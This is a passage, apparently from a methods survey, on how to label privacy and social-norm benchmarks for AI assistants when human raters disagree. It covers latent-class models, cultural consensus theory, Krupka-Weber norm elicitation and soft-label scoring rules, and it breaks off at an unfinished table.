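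The method goes wrong when the raters differ in their standards. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 items split the raters as the surgery case does. Of the other 80, half are plainly appropriate and half plainly inappropriate, and every rater mislabels 5 per cent of them. If step 1 uses majority vote, it labels all 20 contested items "inappropriate". In step 2, the raters who have managed staff then appear to miss 27 per cent of inappropriate disclosures, while the others appear to miss 7 per cent. Step 3 puts the odds that the surgery disclosure is inappropriate at about ten billion to one, and further rounds change nothing.

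This absurd certainty follows from the model's assumptions. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the model gives each item one true label and treats raters' answers as independent once that label is fixed. Twelve objections therefore count as twelve separate pieces of evidence, even if nine come from people who share one outlook. The model also counts any answer that differs from the true label as a mistake, so it can represent a rater who applies a different standard only as one with a higher error rate.

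An extension called GLAD also estimates how hard each item is. The probability that a rater gets an item right is 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1, but only 60 per cent when β is 0.2. GLAD could therefore alert the researcher that the surgery case is hard, but it would still treat one answer as right and eight people's answers as wrong.

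### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture, because they know neither the correct answers nor which people are knowledgeable. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed inferring both from the pattern of agreement among the answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares this to working out the answer key of a test while grading the people who took it.

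One example is a study by Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when Boster asked them again. This suggests that they agreed because they knew the plants.

In the theory, an informant's "competence" D is the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Informants who don't know it guess among the L options, so informant i is right with probability Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ)/L. Two informants give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise match by luck:

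P(i and j match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

With two answer options, the product of two informants' competences, DᵢDⱼ, is twice the proportion of questions on which they match, minus 1. Suppose informants 1 and 2 match on 82 per cent of questions, and each matches informant 3 on 70 per cent. Then D₁D₂ = .64, D₁D₃ = .40 and D₂D₃ = .40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = .64, so informants 1 and 2 each have a competence of .8 and informant 3 has .5. This calculation doesn't require an answer key. The researcher then gives more weight to the answers of more competent informants. In familiar domains, Romney and colleagues got good results from as few as four informants.

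The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that informants answer independently, and that all questions are equally difficult. People who draw on the same knowledge should agree more often than chance, so if some informants reliably disagree, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model does not apply. One possible reason is that the informants do not share knowledge of the subject.

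The surgery case shows this sign. When a rater who has managed staff is paired with one who hasn't, the two agree in only 34 of 100 pairs, which gives a product of −.32. Competence cannot be negative, so if the whole survey looked like this, the researcher would have to abandon the single key. But *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models can't be applied to a single question. They need a set, in which clear items can hide contested ones. In the benchmark of 100 items described above, the 80 clear items raise agreement in mixed pairs to about 79 per cent, and the product rises to an acceptable .58.

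A common test for a shared culture has the same weakness. It compares the strongest pattern in the table of agreements with the next strongest, using the ratio of their eigenvalues, and a ratio above 3 counts as evidence of one shared key. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) ran the test on panels of four characters played by a language model, one panel for each of 20 countries. Every panel passed, with median ratios above 22 for both models tested. Yet the characters split on an average of 9 to 11 per cent of the scenarios, and a benchmark designer could not tell from the ratio which ones.

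It's also doubtful that "competence" always means knowledge. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to answers from ten language models. On some topics the models scored higher than the people who lived there. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score reflects closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. In the surgery case, raters who have never managed anyone agree with one another more than those who have, so they would tend to get higher competence scores. But the raters who have managed staff presumably know more about what a manager needs to be told.

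Agreement can settle what a manioc plant is called, because the name is whatever the community calls it. If norms work the same way, a community divided over whether a disclosure is appropriate has no settled norm for it, and the model has no hidden answer to recover.

### Adjudication by discussion

Another method is adjudication, in which raters first label items separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on, or pass them to somebody with the authority to decide. This works well for slips. A rater who mistakenly thought the manager was having surgery would withdraw the answer as soon as a colleague pointed out the mistake.

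Suppose two raters discuss the surgery case. One has managed staff and accepts the disclosure, while the other has never managed anyone and objects. They would probably notice that the description leaves out whether the colleague consented. If they assume the colleague didn't consent, the first rater may change their mind, and the label becomes "inappropriate". If they assume instead that the manager approved the leave and already knows the reason, the second may change their mind, and the label becomes "appropriate". Either way, the benchmark records a unanimous verdict that depends on an assumption missing from the published item. Detailed written definitions can keep such rulings consistent from item to item. If the raters still disagree, a third person decides, and the label is that person's opinion.

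*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this procedure for 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping oneself safe. A model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions. Two people validated each question, and the researchers settled any disagreements between them.

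People who took the finished test chose the designated action and its justification 92.4 per cent of the time, so the labels reflect something that others can recognise. But the researchers favoured questions with high human agreement, and they rejected 58.3 per cent of the clips they first sampled, partly because some questions were ambiguous or too easy. They also kept a separate task in which the model picks every sensible action, and more than one can be right.

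### Where agent benchmarks get their labels

Benchmarks that rely on law have the clearest claim to a single label. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, ask whether a regulation permits an information flow, prohibits it or doesn't apply. They favour court cases because most have "clean labels with professional judgments". Their 6,351 samples include 2,462 real cases of prohibited flows under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. For permitted flows they had to use companies' privacy policies and invented cases, reasoning that companies write their policies to comply with the law. But a policy is a company's own account of what it does and can't substitute for a ruling. A system might also score well partly by distinguishing privacy policies from court cases.

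The EU's AI Act had produced no cases yet, so the researchers used 3,000 combinations of answers to a compliance questionnaire. GPT-4o wrote a short scenario to fit each combination, and the questionnaire's verdict became the label. These labels are about legality, but an assistant that mentions a colleague's surgery might break no law and still act in a way most people find inappropriate.

Other benchmarks start from a violation and build a scenario around it. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 493 norms from US regulations, research on vulnerable groups, and online workers asked to think of disclosures that would violate privacy norms. Three annotators checked each norm, and it stayed in the dataset if at least two called it privacy-sensitive. Agreement was high, with a multi-rater kappa of .79. GPT-4 then expanded each norm into a story and a record of an agent's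 work before its final message. In one example, an agent that has read John's calendar is about to email John's manager and might reveal that John is looking for another job.

The expected answer to whether the disclosure is acceptable is "No" for every item, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks on these questions. Ebead and colleagues avoid this problem by also scoring whether characters share information when the norms permit it. Treating every disclosure as unacceptable also fits poorly with Guo and colleagues' finding that people usually accept some wordings of a PrivacyLens message and reject others.

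In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulate 125 office tasks in which an agent finds four "essential" entries, which the recipient needs, and four "sensitive" entries, which the agent should withhold. A language model writes the entries to fit these labels, then classifies them without seeing the labels. It rewrites any entry that it misclassifies or finds ambiguous. An entry about a colleague's surgery might become a diagnosis that the colleague had asked the sender to keep secret. Its label would be easy to defend, but the dataset would no longer include the case that divided the raters.

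Three employees checked 200 of these entries, and each agreed with between 82.5 and 95 per cent of the labels. Even after the rewriting, the one who agreed least rejected 35 labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that privacy norms "follow a distribution rather than a single truth", but their scores still use one label per entry.

Designers can avoid the problem of finding the right label by making up the norm themselves. The program that enforces the norm then also determines the label, so no rater has to judge anything. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community such as a café, where a hidden rule might forbid using one of the doors or require people to queue in a zigzag. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on familiar norms. Whenever anyone breaks the rule, a red X appears on them. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out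 the rule and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. The best language model managed this in 55.3 per cent of test episodes.

*LoSoNA* does something similar with group chats. Each of its 38 scenarios has one hidden norm, such as responding to bad news without offering comfort, and the earlier messages show other members following it. The benchmark leaves out scenarios in which a model complied without seeing these examples. The judge decides only whether a reply follows the chosen norm, so a comforting reply fails in a group that doesn't offer comfort.

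In both benchmarks, the single label is indisputable because the designers set the norm. The benchmarks test whether an agent can discover and follow a community's rules, which is a useful skill for an office assistant. We can't use them to decide what the label should be when a community's members disagree, because the same rule applies to everyone in these communities.

### PrivacyAlign

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyAlign* that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is, and that benchmarks for agents should not replace it with automated checks. Their dataset contains 1,350 pairs of messages that an agent might send, with 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Three language models generated the scenarios and messages. A pair qualified only if all three models found both messages sensible, all three found a leak in at least one of them, and most comparisons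 favoured the same message. People probably agree more about these pairs than they would about a random sample.

Raters saw the story, the user's instruction and both messages. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant, chose the better message, and explained their answers. They could revise their answers after reading an automatic summary of each message's contents. The researchers collected at least two annotations for each of the 1,150 training pairs and at least three for each of the 200 test pairs, and sought more when there was no clear majority. They therefore added raters only when the first ones visibly disagreed. Two raters drawn at random from the twenty in the surgery case would agree about half the time, which would make the item look settled.

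| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | .606 |
| Whether a message leaks | 78.4% | .558 |
| Whether a message omits something | 75.8% | .120 |

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to their rarity, another case of the kappa paradox. Raters marked only 16.5 per cent of messages as omitting something, so two raters would agree about 72 per cent of the time by chance. But the same figures imply that when at least one of two raters marked an omission, both did only about 15 per cent of the time. For leaks, the figure is about 68 per cent. Raters had little basis for agreeing on omissions, because they never saw the documents the agent had read and judged mainly by what the other message included.

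The researchers then had four language models judge new messages, with and without the human annotations of the two original messages for the same scenario. With the annotations, average kappa between the models rose from .47 to .71 for leaks and from .25 to .44 for omissions. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since models given the same annotations should agree more.

A better test compares the judges with labels that the researchers wrote themselves for 60 messages. Without annotations, the judges' average kappa with these labels was .45 for leaks and .29 for omissions. It rose to .54 and .37 with annotations of the other message in the pair, and to .59 and .47 with annotations of both. The human raters' majority label had kappas of .62 and .39. The sample is small, and the researchers' "gold" labels are also opinions.

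The annotations were also used to train small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and learns from their scores. One scoring method used a judge that read every annotation for the scenario and was instructed to treat them as guidance, not ground truth. Another used a reward model trained on raters' average preferences and the share of raters who saw a leak. A third, from earlier work, checked messages for listed strings. The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. A "clean" message neither leaks nor omits anything relevant.

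| Training | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| String matching | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on aggregated answers | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The most successful method kept each rater's answer and explanation instead of reducing them to one label. Preserving disagreement may not be why it did better, because this judge also had information about the particular scenario that the reward model lacked. Still, training did not require a single label. Tamber and colleagues accept that privacy norms may be plural, and that combining preferences into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement.

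### When 12 to 8 counts the same as 20 to 0

The main objection to a single label is that it erases the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. Suppose a benchmark has 80 items on which all twenty raters agree and 20 on which they split 12 to 8. One agent gets ten of the unanimous items wrong, and another gets ten of the contested items wrong. Both score 90 per cent. But the first agent contradicted all 200 of the raters' verdicts on the items it missed, while the second contradicted 120 of 200 and would have contradicted 80 even if it had matched the labels.

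Designers can respond by leaving contested items out. The remaining labels are easier to defend, and the score clearly measures whether an agent gets the obvious cases right. But the benchmark then omits the cases where an agent is most likely to get into trouble, so its scores can make a system look better than it is, as Ruiz and colleagues warned.

Another response is to publish a measure of confidence with each label. The original counts would be more informative than the probability from a Dawid-Skene model, and publishing them takes no extra work. The model's probability is unsuitable because it estimates how sure we should be of the label if there is a true one, not how many people object, so it can be close to 1 for the surgery case.

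Defenders can also point out again that the agent must either mention the surgery or not, and that keeping quiet goes against eight raters while speaking goes against twelve. Counting raters is a reasonable way to decide if all objections carry equal weight, but they may not. An agent that mentions the surgery can't take it back, while one that gives only the return date has probably told the manager enough to arrange cover. That is a good argument for the label "inappropriate", and it would be just as good if most raters had thought mentioning the surgery was appropriate.

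The objection is weakest where a legitimate authority has set the rule. If an employer tells its assistants to say when an absent colleague will return but never why they are away, it can test them against that policy with one label per item, regardless of how its staff would have labelled it. Most of what an office assistant writes isn't covered by such a policy, so the labels have to come from people who may disagree.

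## The view that a norm is what people expect others to approve

When we ask raters whether it is appropriate for the assistant to mention the surgery, they can give their own opinion or say what people in that workplace would approve of. If a norm is a social fact, only the second answer is direct evidence of it. A driver in France may believe that the left is the better side of the road, but the norm there is still to drive on the right. On this view, raters should give second-order judgments, which are estimates of what other people judge appropriate.

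An opinion can be widespread without being a norm. Everybody in an office might privately dislike colleagues reheating fish, but if nobody expects anyone else to mind, there is no norm against it. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) summarise the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of the difference in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms. In her account, a rule is a norm in a group if people know that it applies and prefer to follow it provided that enough others follow it and enough others expect them to.

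### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define norms by how people react to behaviour. In their terms, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce mainly because of precedent, such as answering the phone with "hello". A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip. A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large group of people who don't know one another.

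In the surgery case, the assistant could give only the return date or also mention the surgery. If office workers conventionally complain when somebody passes on a colleague's medical news, there is a norm in favour of giving only the date. They don't have to complain to the person responsible, because others learn the norm by hearing about the complaint. The norm also doesn't depend on any one person's beliefs, so a rater who sees no harm in the disclosure does not disprove it.

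Friends and families can have their own standards, based on their history together. Leibo and colleagues count these as a kind of appropriateness but not as norms. Two coworkers who always tell their manager everything about each other might therefore be behaving appropriately, even if a benchmark labels this inappropriate.

The definition is less clear when society is divided. Leibo and colleagues say in one place that everyone takes part in the necessary convention, and in another that a large group of strangers shares it. Suppose half of all offices disapprove of mentioning the surgery and the other half disapprove of withholding it. Under the first description there is no norm, and under the second there are two conflicting norms.

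### The Krupka-Weber task

Researchers usually ask people what they expect others to approve of, because watching offices and counting complaints would be impractical. The most popular method in economics comes from Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Participants read about a situation and rate every action a person in it could take. They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in their session, so they have a reason to set their own opinion aside.

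The scale has four points: "very socially inappropriate" (−1), "somewhat socially inappropriate" (−1/3), "somewhat socially appropriate" (1/3) and "very socially appropriate" (1). Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might all choose it as an easy way to match each other's answers. The method relies on people choosing whatever answer stands out when they have to coordinate without talking. If they share a sense of what is appropriate, the answer that fits it should stand out.

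Krupka and Weber tested the task on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. In the standard version, the first player starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the first player can give or take. The possible outcomes are identical, but participants judged taking more harshly than giving. Each of the 199 participants rated one version.

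| Final split | Action | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | 35% | 51% | 10% | 4% | −.44 |
| $8 and $2 | Take $3 | 55% | 40% | 3% | 1% | −.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 3% | 30% | 61% | 7% | .14 |
| $6 and $4 | Take $1 | 12% | 46% | 36% | 7% | −.09 |
| $0 and $10 | Give $10 | 26% | 13% | 18% | 43% | .18 |

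Norms therefore apply to actions, not just outcomes. An assistant that volunteers the reason for an absence may break a norm that it would not break by confirming what the manager already knows.

The averages have the same weakness as in the example of Ana and Ben. Giving away $4 and giving away all $10 have similar average ratings, but 91 per cent of the ratings for giving $4 were in the middle of the scale, while 69 per cent of those for giving $10 were at the ends.

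Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how other people would play. They estimated that players would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something that influences behaviour, at least when strangers divide small sums.

### A clear norm with a 12 to 8 split

Suppose the twenty raters of the surgery case now do the Krupka-Weber task. Six choose "very socially inappropriate", ten choose "somewhat socially inappropriate" and four choose "somewhat socially appropriate". Sixteen of the twenty therefore expect most people to object, although only twelve object themselves. The average rating is (−6 − 10/3 + 4/3) / 20, or −.40. The ten who chose the most common answer earn the bonus.

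If all twelve objectors expect others to agree with them, four of the eight who accept the disclosure must expect to be in the minority. These four are consistent, because a person can see nothing wrong with something and still know that most people would mind.

Second-order judgments can also make the label depend less on who the raters are. Suppose those four have all managed staff. Of the ten raters with management experience, only three object to the disclosure, but seven expect most people to object. A researcher who recruited only this group would label the disclosure "appropriate" after asking for their own opinions and "inappropriate" after asking what most people think. The second label matches the one from all twenty raters.

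But near-unanimous answers do not show that nearly everyone objects, because the raters are predicting only which answer is most common. If all twenty knew that people split 12 to 8 against the behaviour, all twenty would answer "inappropriate", just as they would if everyone objected. The 16 to 4 result measures how widely people recognise the majority view.

The researcher must also specify whose approval counts. Krupka and Weber describe a study by Burks and Krupka, who used the task at a real firm where financial advisers and their supervisors could have different norms for treating clients. Mismatches in perceived norms were associated with job dissatisfaction. In the surgery case, "most people" could mean the colleague's team, managers or the public, and raters who picture different groups may give different answers even if they all judge correctly.

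Asking raters about the norm might reduce disagreement between those who imagine being the manager and those who imagine being the colleague. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, got much the same norms from dictators, recipients and onlookers in the dictator game, though that is a much simpler case. Roles did matter in the photo study by Hoyle and colleagues, which asked for people's own judgments.

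### Whether payment matters

Paying raters to match one another makes a survey more expensive and harder to explain, and it may be unnecessary. *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments* (Veselý, 2015) found that people gave virtually the same answers with and without payment. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2024) found, in an experiment with more than 1,200 online participants, that how prominently the instructions featured the paid matching made no difference. Unpaid questions about people's own beliefs and their beliefs about others also produced qualitatively identical answers.

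These results mostly come from simple games about dividing money, where the norm is well established. If nearly everyone favours an equal split and knows that others do too, it hardly matters which question they answer. The surgery case is different because some raters' own opinions differ from what they expect others to approve.

Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, ran three studies with 5,114 people to find out when paying participants might matter. In one study, 2,512 participants copied strings of characters and learned whether they had done better or worse than someone else. They then rated how appropriate it would be to give the better performer a bonus, aiming to match the most common rating. Without payment for matching, the ratings averaged .71 among those who had done better and .63 among those who had done worse. With payment, both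 groups averaged .67.

Payment therefore removed a small self-serving bias. In another of the studies, participants with nothing at stake rated three everyday situations, and payment did not significantly improve their attention or understanding. A benchmark designer could probably do without payment for most items, but might want it when raters have an interest in the answer. For instance, people who manage staff may want assistants to tell them why somebody is away.

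Fallucchi and colleagues also checked whether participants understood that the task was to match other people's ratings. In the study of everyday situations, only 57 per cent of unpaid participants and 60 per cent of paid ones picked the right description of the task. In the copying study, the figures were 61 and 72 per cent. Everyone then saw the correct answer, but some may still have given their own opinions, so the ratings probably mix second-order judgments with personal views.

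### When a language model makes the choice

The money-splitting experiment described earlier, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, also used the Krupka-Weber task. 1,153 people in the UK rated eleven ways of dividing £10. The equal split had the highest average rating whether a person or a language model made it, but the model got lower ratings for eight splits, including the equal split. The largest gap was .21, when the recipient got £4.

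The participants were trying to predict other people's ratings, so the gap shows that people expect one another to judge a model more harshly than a person for the same choice. It doesn't only reflect private unease about AI.

In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a person and a model rejecting a human's offer. But they considered it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a model than one from a human. The difference was clearest for generous offers, which would have given the person more than half the money.

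The 2,658 people in the two experiments rated decisions about money, so shifts of the same size may not apply to private information. If they did, labels based on a human secretary's behaviour would still be right for obvious violations, because a shift of .2 would not move them to the other side of the scale. Borderline cases would need new ratings that name an AI assistant as the sender.

### Measuring several norms at once

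The Krupka-Weber task assumes that there is a single norm. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, tested an alternative, the Norm-Drawing Task, on issues that divide Americans. They asked 996 people about three of seven issues each, such as immigration and gun violence. Half guessed the most common rating of each policy, as in the Krupka-Weber task. The other half described up to nine views people might hold and estimated how many people out of 100 held each one.

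In this task, a view is a set of ratings for all the policies under an issue. For disclosures to a manager, for example, a respondent can describe both Ben's view that an assistant should never give the reason for a colleague's absence and Ana's view that it can if the colleague has consented.

The payment depends on how far a respondent's estimates overlap with other people's:

overlap = Σᵢ min(sᵢ, s̄ᵢ)

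Here sᵢ is the share that the respondent gives to view i, and s̄ᵢ is the average share that others give it. Suppose a respondent gives 60 to Ben's view and 40 to Ana's. On average, others give 45 to Ben's view, 35 to Ana's and 20 to a third view, which is that the assistant can give the reason whenever it is useful. The overlap is 45 + 35 = 80, so the respondent has an 80 per cent chance of earning the $1 bonus. Respondents do best by including minority views that they expect others to report, whereas in the Krupka-Weber task they earn nothing for knowing about a minority.

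The method recovered views similar to those of both parties without mentioning either party. On immigration, the two most prominent views resembled what separate groups of Republicans and Democrats had said about their own parties. But respondents expected only 35 per cent of Americans to hold either of them. When others tried to name a single American norm on such divisive issues, their answers were not very informative.

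Dividing people into groups doesn't always produce one norm per group. Democrats estimated that 76 per cent of their party approved of same-sex couples both dating and marrying. On gun violence, Republicans estimated that only 13 per cent of their party held even the most common view. If managers are as divided about disclosures as Republicans are about guns, a "manager norm" would be no more informative than a general one.

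People also found it harder to match one another in the Krupka-Weber task on issues where the Norm-Drawing Task revealed more diverse views. A benchmark designer could therefore treat a low match rate as a warning that an item needs the longer method. A high match rate doesn't necessarily mean that people agree, since they can match by all recognising which view has a narrow majority.

### GPT-4.5 and the average of 555 raters

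If a norm is what people collectively approve of, a system could know it better than any individual does. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. There were also 555 American raters, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

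The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. Its estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were off by .68 points on average. By this measure, it was closer to the average than any of the 555 raters. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, which the raters had to use, it still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, three later models beat between 96 and 99 per cent of the raters.

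The comparison is unfair to the raters, because they gave their own ratings while the model predicted the average. If twelve people rate the surgery disclosure 2 and eight rate it 7, the average is 4. Every rater is then off by 2 or 3 points, even if they all know the average, and a model that answers 4 beats all of them. Rounding doesn't fix this, because 4 is already a whole number.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but they argue that a rating of appropriateness reflects how someone perceives a shared norm more than what that person prefers. If so, a rater far from the average has misjudged the norm, and the comparison is reasonable. This is plausible for behaviour such as fighting in church, where few people would distinguish their own opinion from everyone else's, but much less so for contested items, where raters may know that others disagree with them.

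A fairer test, which the researchers suggest, would ask people to predict the average too. Their results show that language models can predict average American judgments very accurately, but not that the models can identify the norms better than the people who live by them.

Some of the largest errors show how much ratings depend on what people imagine. Raters gave reading in church an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the raters thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a solitary and possibly disruptive activity. The four models' errors also tended to go in the same direction, so asking several models would not necessarily correct them.

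### When people misjudge one another

People can misjudge what others privately think, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose the surgery case were reversed, so that twelve raters accept the disclosure and eight object, but sixteen still expect most people to object. The second-order label would be "inappropriate", even though most of the raters accept the disclosure.

Whether that label is a mistake depends on how people behave. If they complain about such disclosures because they assume everyone else disapproves, the pattern of sanctioning is real, and so is the norm under Leibo and colleagues' definition. If they wouldn't complain, the raters have described a norm that doesn't exist. We can't tell which is true from survey answers alone. Even if the norm is real, it doesn't follow that an assistant should help maintain a rule that most people privately reject. Leibo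 and colleagues accept that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour.

Leibo and colleagues also suggest that such misjudgments might arise because people usually mention only the option they like best, so others rarely hear about their second choice. In an office, some people might say that managers should be told why a colleague is away, while others say that managers should be told nothing. Giving only the return date might be both groups' second choice, but a newcomer would never hear this and might conclude that there are only two acceptable answers.

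The Krupka-Weber task makes it difficult to tell how often people misjudge what others approve of. Panizza and colleagues compared partisans' own views with their guesses about the most common answer in their party and found no significant difference in 39 of 48 comparisons. Among the exceptions, Republicans approved of background checks for gun buyers more than they expected their party to, and Democrats did the same for nuclear power. But this doesn't prove that either group was wrong, because if 40 per cent of a party approves of a policy and everyone knows it, nobody will name approval as the most common answer.

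The two-step method that Charness and colleagues trace to Bicchieri and Xiao would help separate these possibilities. Participants first give their own opinion, without payment, and then earn money for correctly guessing how many others gave a particular answer. A rater of the surgery case might accept the disclosure but guess that 12 of the 20 object. The researcher could then compare the actual split with the expected one. The method takes longer, and people may hide their real opinions on sensitive subjects.

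Neither method helps much if no norm has formed yet. Charness and colleagues warn that asking people to name a single answer can produce an apparent norm where none exists. There may be no norm yet for office assistants, in which case raters who expect most people to object may be applying the norm for human colleagues.

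## The view that the label should be the whole distribution of answers

A benchmark designer can keep the soft label for the surgery case, .60 inappropriate and .40 appropriate, instead of choosing one answer or asking raters to guess what other people think. A system then scores well if it predicts that about 60 per cent of people would object. Nobody has to decide which raters were right, because the label describes how people judge the case, and a system's prediction of this can be right or wrong.

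Supporters of this view mainly argue that a majority label doesn't show how divided people were, and that this information is useful. An assistant can send a message if it expects nearly everyone to accept it, and ask the user first if it expects people to be divided. A benchmark with majority labels does not reward an assistant for telling these situations apart.

### From crowd truth to human label variation

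The idea is older than today's language models. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. They asked online workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. All the workers chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence saying that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", in this case a sign that the second sentence is vague.

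Their alternative, "crowd truth", recorded how many workers chose each relation. They also criticised long guidelines, which raise agreement by forcing raters into choices they may not believe in. But they dropped answers from workers they considered low quality, meaning those who consistently disagreed with the crowd and rarely agreed with any other individual. The raters who accept the surgery disclosure would probably pass this test, because they agree with one another, but a rater with a standard nobody else shared might not.

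Aroyo and Welty claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which is a stronger claim than they needed. A designer can record how people's answers differ without taking a position on whether some people are wrong.

The term "human label variation" comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. According to Plank, a single label makes sense for whether an image contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank also noted that most papers proposing new ways of learning from disagreement still tested their models against one label per item.

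### Scoring a predicted distribution

If one model predicts that 60 per cent of people would object to the surgery disclosure and another predicts 95 per cent, both match the majority label. To tell them apart, researchers compare the share of raters who gave each answer k (hₖ) with the share the model predicts (pₖ).

| Measure | Formula | Predicts 60% | Predicts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −Σₖ hₖ ln pₖ | .67 | 1.23 |
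| Squared error (Brier score) | (p − h)² for "inappropriate" | 0 | .12 |
| Manhattan distance | Σₖ \|pₖ − hₖ\| | 0 | .70 |

Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model that gives a low probability to an answer many raters chose. If the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one rater chose, the penalty is infinite. The measure is awkward for contested items because a perfect prediction does not score zero, and so can look worse than an imperfect prediction about a clear case. The best possible cross-entropy for the surgery case is .67, while a model that predicts 95 per cent of raters will object, on an item where everyone does, gets .05.

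Subtracting the best possible score solves this problem. The result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the model that predicts 60 per cent and .56 for the one that predicts 95. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses it instead of a common check on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because that check covers only the most likely answer.

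*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses squared error, summed over all the answers, which doubles the .12 in the table. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only predicting the true shares gives the best expected score. Manhattan distance is easier to interpret but lacks this property. If 90 per cent of a population would object to a disclosure and a benchmark has five raters per item, all five will object 59 per cent of the time. Under Manhattan distance, a model therefore does better on average by predicting 100 per cent than by predicting 90.

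On an ordered scale, the size of a miss also matters. Suppose the twelve objectors in the surgery case choose "somewhat inappropriate" on a four-point scale and the other eight choose "somewhat appropriate". One model predicts the objectors' answers correctly but predicts "very appropriate" for the other 40 per cent. A worse model predicts "very inappropriate" for that 40 per cent. Both have a Manhattan distance of .80. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of answers that would have to move by the number of steps, taking the shortest route. The first model's misplaced answers have to move one step, from "very appropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", which gives .40. The worse model's have to move two steps, which gives .80.

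Researchers sometimes test only whether a model can identify contested items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares the variance of people's answers, p(1 − p), with the variance the model predicts. The surgery case has a variance of .24. A model that predicted that only 40 per cent of people would object would also give a variance of .24, so the paper measures the gap between the distributions as well.

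All these scores need to be compared with a baseline. Ruiz and colleagues used squared error for three questions about TikTok posts on which their raters often split, such as whether a post was intolerant. They tested six models from two families and averaged five runs to estimate each model's prediction. Always predicting an even split could not score worse than .25, yet ten of the models' 18 scores were worse than that. Larger models were not reliably better. On intolerance, for example, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored .17 and the 27-billion version scored .31. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident, which worsens their predictions when people disagree, although it helps when people agree.

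### The LeWiDi-2025 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which research teams test their systems on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third edition of Learning With Disagreements, which attracted submissions from 15 teams. It used four datasets:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
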